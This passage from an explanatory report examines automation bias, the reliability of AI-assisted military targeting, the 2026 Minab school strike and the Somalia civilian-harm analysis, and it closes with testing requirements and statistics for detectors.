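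*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age who did the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, and when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

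The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. Five easier rounds per cadet, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, would give about 519 rounds with advice, almost the same as the 516 in the analysis.

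West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study cannot show that this teaching made the difference. The researchers surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants always studied the aircraft before receiving advice. Analysts who see the software's box as soon as they open an image do not have the protection of looking at it unaided first.

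### Trained operators and sonar images

Evidence from people who do this work is scarcer. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. The personnel searched real sonar images to which artificial targets had been added. In some sessions, software circled possible targets, with errors like those of systems in service.

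The circles made almost no difference. Rested operators found 79.4 percent of the main targets with them and 78.7 percent without. They accepted 21 to 27 percent of the false circles. They also rejected 17 to 22 percent of the correct ones, and so lost some targets that the software had marked. Matzen's participants gained more from their software, perhaps because a letter in a box is easier to check than a shadow on a sonar image.

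The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and repeated the task during the night and the next morning. They found as many targets as before, but their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. In real missions, such ratings help determine which vessels or divers go to investigate. The study had no night session without the software, so it does not show whether the circles helped tired operators.

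Experience is not a dependable safeguard either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists followed AI advice more often, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Training can help with specific tasks. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts were at first no better than the general public at telling AI-generated images from photographs. After brief training, they did better and wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. That skill helps analysts detect forged images but not find a launcher that the software missed.

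### Patriot and Aegis

Two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, show how training and procedure can change the way people use similar machines. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Crews can identify each track themselves, let the system identify it and then decide whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves only moments to decide. Reviewers later criticised the training for relying on rote drills instead of having crews practise judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of the friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

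The invasion was also a hard test for any identification system. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a threat, it would have produced 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones. According to the news site Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, the second after the Army had introduced new measures to keep people in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

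The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track on Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe could fail. But in 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* trusted the system too little and, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

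*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation for the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents, namely flaws in how the military bought the systems and developed their software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Better-trained crews could not have repaired that fault themselves. Comparing so few accidents from different wars cannot show how much training matters, but human approval alone did not prevent them.

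### The case for teaming

Supporters of automated analysis argue that people and software do better together than either alone. In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described a test in which software showed analysts where to look. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the combination scored above 95 percent, compared with 44 percent for the software alone and about 85 percent for people alone. The work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320, because analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves.

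O'Callaghan gave no sample size and did not define the 95 percent. If it was precision, the team could still have missed many targets. For example, if 100 vehicles are present and the software marks 90 of them, along with 115 other objects, its precision is 44 percent. If analysts then keep 88 of the true detections and only 4 of the false ones, precision rises to 96 percent, but 12 vehicles are missing from their report.

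The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He had little information about why the software had chosen them.

O'Callaghan, an official, was summarising an unpublished test of a programme he helped to lead. Manson's account is one user's experience, retold by a journalist, and does not include the number of accepted targets that were wrong. Both may be accurate, because analysts may check carefully in a test, and good results may then encourage later users to check less.

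### How much time does each target get?

The pace of the war with Iran in 2026 limited how much checking was possible. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. No staffing figure is given here, but if 20 reviewers had each worked 12 hours a day and done nothing else, they would have had a combined 14,400 minutes a day, or about 42 per target.

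| Candidates per day | Basis | Minutes each, one reviewer | Minutes each, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | Average number of targets struck | 42 | 21 |
| 1,000 | Reported capacity before language models | 14 | 7 |
| 5,000 | Reported capacity with language models | Under 3 | Under 1.5 |

Forty-two minutes may be enough to compare several images of a building, but that figure holds only if every candidate became a strike. If reviewers rejected two of every three, they would have had to examine about 1,026 candidates a day, at 14 minutes each. They would have had less time on busy days. But planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, and there may have been far more than 20 reviewers. With 100 reviewers, even 5,000 candidates a day would get 14 minutes each.

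Reviewers spend none of this time searching for what the software missed. If one analyst needs 320 minutes to search 700 square kilometres, 20 reviewers could search 45 such areas a day, but they would have no time to check candidates. The strike figures also do not measure accuracy, an issue that drew public attention after the deadly strike on a school in Minab.

### Which changes to the review could help?

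In a blind second reading, another analyst examines the image without seeing the software's boxes or the first analyst's answer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment that supports hiding them. Researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search, and examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's best match. Changing how the software presents its cues can also help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 32 percent of cancers with one form of presentation and 21 percent with another, with no increase in false alarms, although the two forms were tested in separate experiments.

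Blind reading is the most direct way to find objects the software did not mark, but it is too slow to use everywhere. In the example with 20 reviewers, a tenth of their time would be enough for blind searches of about four 700-square-kilometre areas a day. If planners chose the areas at random, the results would also give a running estimate of how much the software misses.

Supervisors can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding false boxes to some images, removing correct boxes from others, and counting how many of these errors reviewers catch. If they catch 150 of 200, their estimated success rate is 75 percent, give or take about 6 points. Planted errors may also keep people alert. In Matzen's tests, participants used software that was right 90 percent of the time. They found 44 percent of unmarked Ts when two thirds of the software's errors were false boxes, but only 26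 percent when one third were. This is weak evidence because each participant saw only four to eight unmarked Ts. But too many false boxes can make people ignore correct ones. Supervisors must also remove every planted target before anyone can order a strike on it.

Displaying uncertainty helps only if the numbers are right. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, so they responded to information about how well it had been tested. But a detector has no confidence score to display for a launcher it missed. A notice that the detector found only 30 percent of tanks in recent tests on snow would give analysts a reason to search the unmarked areas. A general warning may not be enough, since telling Matzen's participants to watch for unmarked targets did not help them find more.

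A rule could also require reviewers to give a reason before accepting a target, such as a visible launch tube and a second image that confirms it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. That finding supports the idea, but it is not a test of written reasons. Under time pressure, reviewers may paste the same sentence each time. If only rejections require an explanation, accepting takes less work, which will encourage reviewers to accept. Writing for one minute per target would take 7 percent of the available time at 1,000 candidates a day and 35 percent at 5,000.

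Limiting the pace of review leaves time for the other measures. If each candidate must get at least 20 minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 720 a day, and checking 5,000 would take about 139 reviewers. Waiting is risky when a launcher may drive away or fire within minutes. Commanders could therefore set a shorter minimum for urgent threats and a longer one for buildings, which don't move.

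## What have errors in real operations shown?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures, mostly in how people stored, checked and passed on information about the site.

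The missiles struck at 10.45 am, an hour into the operation, according to a statement by the provincial governor cited by Amnesty International. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) points out that only the US fired Tomahawks in that war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By September the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

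### The site and its records

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had photographs of its pupils online and appeared in Iranian business listings, Newser reports. The school was still less than 100 yards from the base.

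In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed its classification as an IRGC facility.

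Reports differ on the age of the information that planners used. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times reported that they relied on imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But imagery that old would date from early 2019, when the wall, the entrance and the playground markings were already there. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse, or officials may have failed to recognise a school in it. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the opening targets, including the data on the base, was more than ten years old. Information that old could predate the wall.

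### From the database to the target list

Some of the outdated records carried a warning. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for information that needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set them aside. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Analysts had started updating the records, but they began with mobile and more threatening targets and had not finished when the war started. This order makes sense for tracking locations, since a launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed sites until last, even though a building's use can change while its location stays the same.

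The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that planners had only days to assess and approve these targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly beforehand. The Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.

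The officials said some staff at Central Command expected Maven to point out outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often understand this differently in practice. This resembles the automation bias seen in experiments, except that the staff trusted the software to perform a check that may not have been one of its functions.

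Two further checks might have exposed the error. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command ordered it. The other check was a review by a team that specializes in preventing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

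Reviewers who all depend on the same record add little to each other's checks. If three people each have an 80 percent chance of noticing a wrong classification and work from independent evidence, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they only check the target against the same wrong database entry, all three will miss the error every time. The New Indian Express reports that the Minab target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout.

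### How many people died?

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 but listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which add up to 155. Amnesty International also put the toll at 156, including 120 children.

Other figures are higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 people, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites the same media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children and then added the adults again. The counts of 156 and 157 are probably the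 most reliable, because they come with a breakdown and closely agree. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, has also published the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Outsiders can use such a list to check for double counting.

### Competing explanations

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike, so most explanations come from unnamed officials. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the strike to human mistakes. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* summarises the UN mission's own conclusions.

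| Account | What went wrong | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Officials from the Pentagon's inquiry (Los Angeles Times) | Old intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven | Many people at several stages |
| CNN's sources (Aydogan) | Commanders set aside warnings about old records | Senior commanders |
| Sources who blame people (Semafor, Newser) | Analysts missed the changes in the images or did not enter them in databases | Staff throughout the targeting process |
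| Palantir (Los Angeles Times) | Problems in intelligence that the company neither supplies nor checks | Not the company or its software |
| UN fact-finding mission (Reuters) | US forces failed to verify that the building was a military target | The United States, for acting recklessly |

Most of these accounts can be true together because they concern different steps. The hardest to reconcile are the reports that alerts marked the old records and that staff were waiting for Maven to mark them. The alerts may have existed in the target-development platform but not carried over into Maven. A Maven user would then have seen no warning and might have taken an old record for a current one. If the alerts were visible in Maven, the staff were right to expect them, and whoever ignored them was at fault. Publishing the inquiry could show which of these happened.

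Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, also puts the blame on people. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, the targeting profession declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Shanahan has an interest in the reputation of a programme he helped to build, as Palantir has in the reputation of its product. But a shortage of trained staff would help to explain why nobody corrected the record in seven years.

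The UN mission went further than the unnamed officials. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and so was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. It also reported that the US had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but had not adequately verified it. The mission judged that the US knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and that the strike amounted to a war crime. The accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry do not mention the commander. They could still be consistent with the mission's report if planners had new information about a person at the base and an old record that placed the school inside it. The mission had no help from the US, which did not answer its three letters, and the State Department has said it gives the findings no credibility.

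No public evidence shows that a recognition model chose the school. The building had been listed in the database as an IRGC facility for years, and it entered Maven with that label. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Maven combines and ranks existing records, so this does not mean that a recognition model classified an image of the school as a military building. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no published account traces the Minab target to Claude. Central Command has declined to comment on any role AI may have played.

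The military has also done less analysis than usual. Within a week of the strike, analysts completed the initial stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible, Cohen reports. Normally the Defense Intelligence Agency would then have reviewed all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace it. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and Central Command let only a handful of officers see them. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes to avoid similar mistakes.

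### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a later Bloomberg report. The software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public sources on civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also pays more attention to civilian harm, though Bloomberg could not establish whether this reflects the war with Iran (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

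A person familiar with the new software told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is little evidence of how well it works without the number of anomalies it missed or raised wrongly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have an outdated classification, and the software flags 80 percent of these along with 5 percent of the others. Analysts would receive 65 flagged targets, 16 of them outdated, which is a manageable number to check and far fewer than 1,000. The other four outdated targets would stay on the list unflagged, and analysts might be less likely to recheck them than they would be without the software.

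Comparing the target record with public sources would have had a good chance of exposing the error at Minab, because the school had a presence online. Such a check would be less likely to identify a clinic in a converted house or a recently opened shelter. Maven also cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst removes a target in Maven but nobody changes the database, the same wrong record could reappear in the next campaign. *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* (72news.ru) reports that some defence officials and experts have privately warned that the risk of another such strike remains high.

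### A vehicle that people had missed

The error at Minab was in the record. In an earlier case, Maven's recognition software seems to have made a correct detection that contributed to an attack on civilians. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press.

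*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle carrying Barakat and two friends after people had overlooked it, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters opened fire, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the case, but never released the results.

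Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, and no released document confirms it. It is also unknown what else the commander knew about the vehicle, or what the software displayed. If the account is right, though, the detection would have counted as a success in a test of the software, because the software found a vehicle that was there and recall was higher than with people alone.

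Better recall can increase the number of mistaken attacks even if every detection is correct. Suppose 100 vehicles pass near a series of raids, and 95 of them are civilian. Commanders wrongly judge 10 percent of the civilian vehicles they know about to be hostile. If people notice 60 percent of all vehicles, commanders assess 57 civilian ones and misjudge about 6. If software raises the share to 90 percent, they assess about 86 and misjudge about 9. They also find more of the hostile vehicles, so the software may still be worth having. But commanders have to judge each vehicle more accurately to keep the number of civilian victims the same.

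### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

Single cases cannot show whether software makes civilian harm more or less common overall. Shabibi tried to answer this question for Somalia in an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026. Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The US had already carried out raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group Al Shabaab. Shabibi compared civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival and found that it increased afterwards, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

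The result is evidence against claims that the software has made US strikes safer. It does not show that the software caused the increase, because the US has never disclosed which strikes used Maven. An analysis by date therefore has to treat every strike after December 2017 as potentially affected, including any that did not use Maven.

Other things changed as well. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the strikes then became more frequent. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" compared with the wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Recording can change too, as journalists and human rights groups pay more attention to a conflict. The number of casualties in a record depends on all of these:

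Recorded casualties = *N* × *h* × *s*

where *N* is the number of strikes, *h* the average number of civilians harmed per strike and *s* the share of casualties that somebody records. Only a change in *h* could show that strikes had become more or less harmful, and looser rules can raise *h* without any change in software.

The figures below are invented, to show how misleading the total can be.

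| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 20 | 50 |
| Civilians harmed per strike | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Civilians actually harmed | 10 | 20 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 70% |
| Casualties in the record | 5 | 14 |
| Recorded casualties per strike | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In this example the average strike became 20 percent less harmful, but recorded casualties almost tripled. Dividing recorded casualties by the number of strikes removes most of the increase but leaves a small rise, which comes entirely from better recording. The same calculation can also miss an increase in harm, for instance if a war moves into areas journalists cannot reach.

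Researchers often deal with such problems by comparing the change in one place with the change in a similar place that did not get the new technology. That is difficult here because Maven went to Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, and each war had its own rules and press coverage. A comparison of strikes with and without Maven in the same country and year would be better, particularly if it accounted for the type of target and whether the strike was planned in advance. The Pentagon presumably has the records for this. Even that comparison could make the software look worse than it was if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest cases.

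The early models may have made targeting less accurate, since by Manson's account more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage. Whether those errors led to strikes depends on how many of them people caught, and no one has published that figure. The analysis also concerns software that is now about nine years old, so even if it had isolated the early models' effect, it would be weak evidence about today's models.

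### What a correct detection leaves open

A detector that drew a box around the Minab school and labelled it "building" would have been right. An image may contain clues to a building's use, such as a playground or a separate gate, but software will report them only if developers have trained it to. Many buildings have no such clues, and barracks, offices and schools can have the same kind of roof. From above, a van carrying three farm workers may look exactly like one carrying three fighters.

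A detection also gives little information about who is present. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and the missiles hit during classes. An image taken on a Friday, or at night, would have shown an empty playground. Cameras can count people outdoors over several days, which gives planners an idea of when a place is busy, but they cannot see through the roof of a two-storey school. The dead included seven parents and a bus driver, who would not have been on a list of pupils and staff.

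A detector's confidence score applies to the image it analyzed and does not account for later changes at the site. If 1 percent of the sites in a target database change their use each year, about 10 of 1,000 records will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent). A detector run on the old images would give the same labels and scores after one year as after ten. Displaying the dates of the latest image and the last human review beside each target would let commanders see how old the information is, although CNN's sources say that commanders had warnings of this kind before Minab and approved the strikes anyway.

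## What reliability has to be shown before and after a system enters service?

The main US, British and NATO documents on military AI all require reliability and testing, but none sets a maximum error rate. Each programme decides, for example, how many launchers a detector may miss.

### Official definitions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It separately defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

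Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 90 percent of launchers in the desert. The detector does so, but it finds only 30 percent in snow. It is reliable by this definition, because snow was not among the given conditions, but it is not robust. A supplier could therefore meet a reliability requirement by keeping the list of conditions short. Neither definition contains a number. Since every detector sometimes fails, somebody still has to write the requirement that "as required" refers to and state in it how much failure is acceptable.

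In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that AI systems must have explicit, well-defined uses and that the department must test their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their lives. NATO members agreed on almost the same wording in 2021, but replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness" and added a reference to certification procedures. JSP 936, a directive that Britain's defence ministry issued in 2024, builds on an earlier British principle that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

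| Document | Main demand on reliability | Whom it binds | Who sets the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence AI principles, 2020 | Testing within defined uses, throughout the system's life | Pentagon organisations, by memo | Each programme |
| NATO principles, 2021 | The same, with certification procedures | Member states, as a political commitment | Each member state or NATO body |
| NATO revised strategy, 2024 | Repeats the 2021 principles and plans shared testing facilities | Member states, as a political commitment | Each member state or NATO body |
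| British JSP 936, 2024 | Evidence that a system is dependable, in proportion to its risks | The defence ministry and armed forces | Each project |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Reliable and robust design, backed by testing | US national security agencies | Each agency or programme |

A formally binding document can still have little effect. The Pentagon followed its 2020 principles with six "tenets" for responsible AI in 2021, also in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal programmes, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Her team surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some for target recognition and surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned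 with the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. NSPM-11 has more authority because it is a presidential order to the agencies, but nobody can enforce it in court.

NATO set up a review board to turn its principles into practical tools, including a certification standard. Once the board issues the standard, NATO's own bodies will have to comply with it, while member states can choose whether to use it. It will be a process standard covering how an organisation develops and checks its software, and a well-run process could still produce a detector with poor recall. The board also has to avoid creating unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO planned a network of test centres across the alliance and a baseline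 of good practice for testing and certification.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so EU members rely on national rules and on NATO. In a 2021 position paper, China called on all states to make military AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, but proposed no test or threshold.

### NSPM-11's testing deadlines

The memorandum gave US agencies 90 or 120 days to produce the more detailed rules on which its definitions depend.

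| Task | Responsible | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Plan access to computing, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money | White House science adviser and budget office | 3 September |
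| Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Pentagon, intelligence director and National Security Agency (NSA) | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation | Pentagon, through the NSA, and intelligence director | 3 October |

No public announcement appears to confirm that the agencies met any of these deadlines, but this is only weak evidence that they missed them. The standard testing methods, for example, first go to two White House officials for review, and the agencies will publish them only "where appropriate". Reconnaissance software would benefit most from those methods, because two programmes that measure recall in different ways cannot compare their results.

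Observers disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains two milder assessments. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. It moves the testing of advanced models from a civilian standards body, where it was voluntary, into the national security agencies. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum it replaced, but doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry it out. The memorandum's text supports Nguyen and Horowitz, since it requires both faster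 adoption and rigorous testing. How much programmes test in practice will depend on the missing methods.

### What would a test have to show?

Before testers can judge a detector, someone has to decide what it must achieve. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study requested by the Air Force, calls this a fundamental and persistent challenge. Requirements for an aircraft or a radio mostly stay fixed during development, but a recognition model can behave differently after every update. The study warns against specifications that are too broad or too narrow. With a very narrow requirement, testers might have to reject a model that missed one specified figure, even if it did better than expected overall.

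A usable requirement for a launcher detector might set an operating envelope of the approved camera, 1,000 to 3,000 metres, April to October, and two named regions. Within that envelope, the detector would have to find at least 80 percent of launchers that are at least 12 pixels wide, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 empty tiles. A commander who wants to use the detector in January can then see that nobody has shown it works in winter.

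Testers would also need to report results separately for each sensor, region, season and type of object, because a system can do well on average and still fail in some conditions. If 900 of 1,000 test launchers stand on sand and 100 on snow, a detector that finds 95 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second has an overall recall of 89.5 percent. It would meet a requirement of 80 percent despite missing 60 percent of the launchers on snow.

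Trials with degraded images should increase haze, darkness or compression in steps, as the corruption benchmarks do, and keep the confidence threshold fixed. This shows users the level of degradation at which performance starts to fall sharply.

Resistance to deception is harder to test because the tester has to guess what an opponent will do. The National Academies committee found that research on attacks mostly assumes the attacker has full access to the model, which is unlikely if the military protects its systems properly. It also found that defences designed for known attacks do not work against new ones. Even the best available tests may not reveal a poisoned model. Passing a deception trial therefore shows resistance only to the tricks the testers tried. These should include nets, decoys and paint. The committee recommended that the Air Force set up a permanent group to attack its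 own AI systems, and that testers then repeat the attacks that worked.

The committee also wanted tests to include the people who use the software, but the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI systems work together.

### How many trials are enough?

A test without any errors is less reassuring than it sounds. Let *p* be the detector's true error rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95 percent confidence, testers solve

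(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a detector makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A detector that errs 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without an error about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a rate just below 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and frames of drone video are not. Suppose a test has 3,000 frames without an error, which the simple formula would turn into a bound of 0.1 percent. The frames come from 30 flights with 100 frames each. Frames from one flight look much alike, so if the detector is right on one, it will probably be right on the next. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

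Effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames per flight and *ρ* the correlation between results within a flight. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 3,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 59. The bound on the error rate rises to about 5 percent, roughly fifty times the figure that the number of frames suggested.

Longer flights hardly help, because 1,000 frames per flight instead of 100 would give the test 30,000 frames but an effective sample of only 60. Increasing the number of flights to about 150, with 100 frames each, would lower the bound to 1 percent. The correlation is uncertain, and testers have to estimate it from other trials because a test without errors gives no information about it. A cautious tester would count each flight as a single trial, which gives a bound of about 10 percent for 30 flights.

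Real detectors make errors, so a more typical result would be 80 launchers found out of 100. If the 100 cases are independent, the true recall probably lies between 71 and 87 percent. Splitting the same launchers equally among five regions leaves 20 in each. If the detector found 16 of the 20 in one region, its true recall there could be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether it meets an 80 percent requirement.

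The number of test cases needed grows quickly with the size of the operating envelope. Three sensors, four seasons, five regions and ten types of object make 600 combinations, and 20 independent examples of each would make 12,000, or 1,200 for each type of object. Testers may be able to collect that many for a common lorry, but nobody has even hundreds of independent images of a new Chinese missile launcher. Testers can reduce the number by concentrating on the combinations that commanders are most likely to need, or by assuming that the effect of one factor does not depend on another. For instance, if they assume that snow lowers recall equally for every vehicle, they can measure the effect on lorries alone. They should state that assumption next to the result, because it could be wrong.

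False alarms take less effort to test, since empty ground is easy to photograph. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 independent empty tiles with no false alarms. Neighbouring tiles from one satellite image are correlated, so the test tiles should come from many places and dates.

### Retesting after an update

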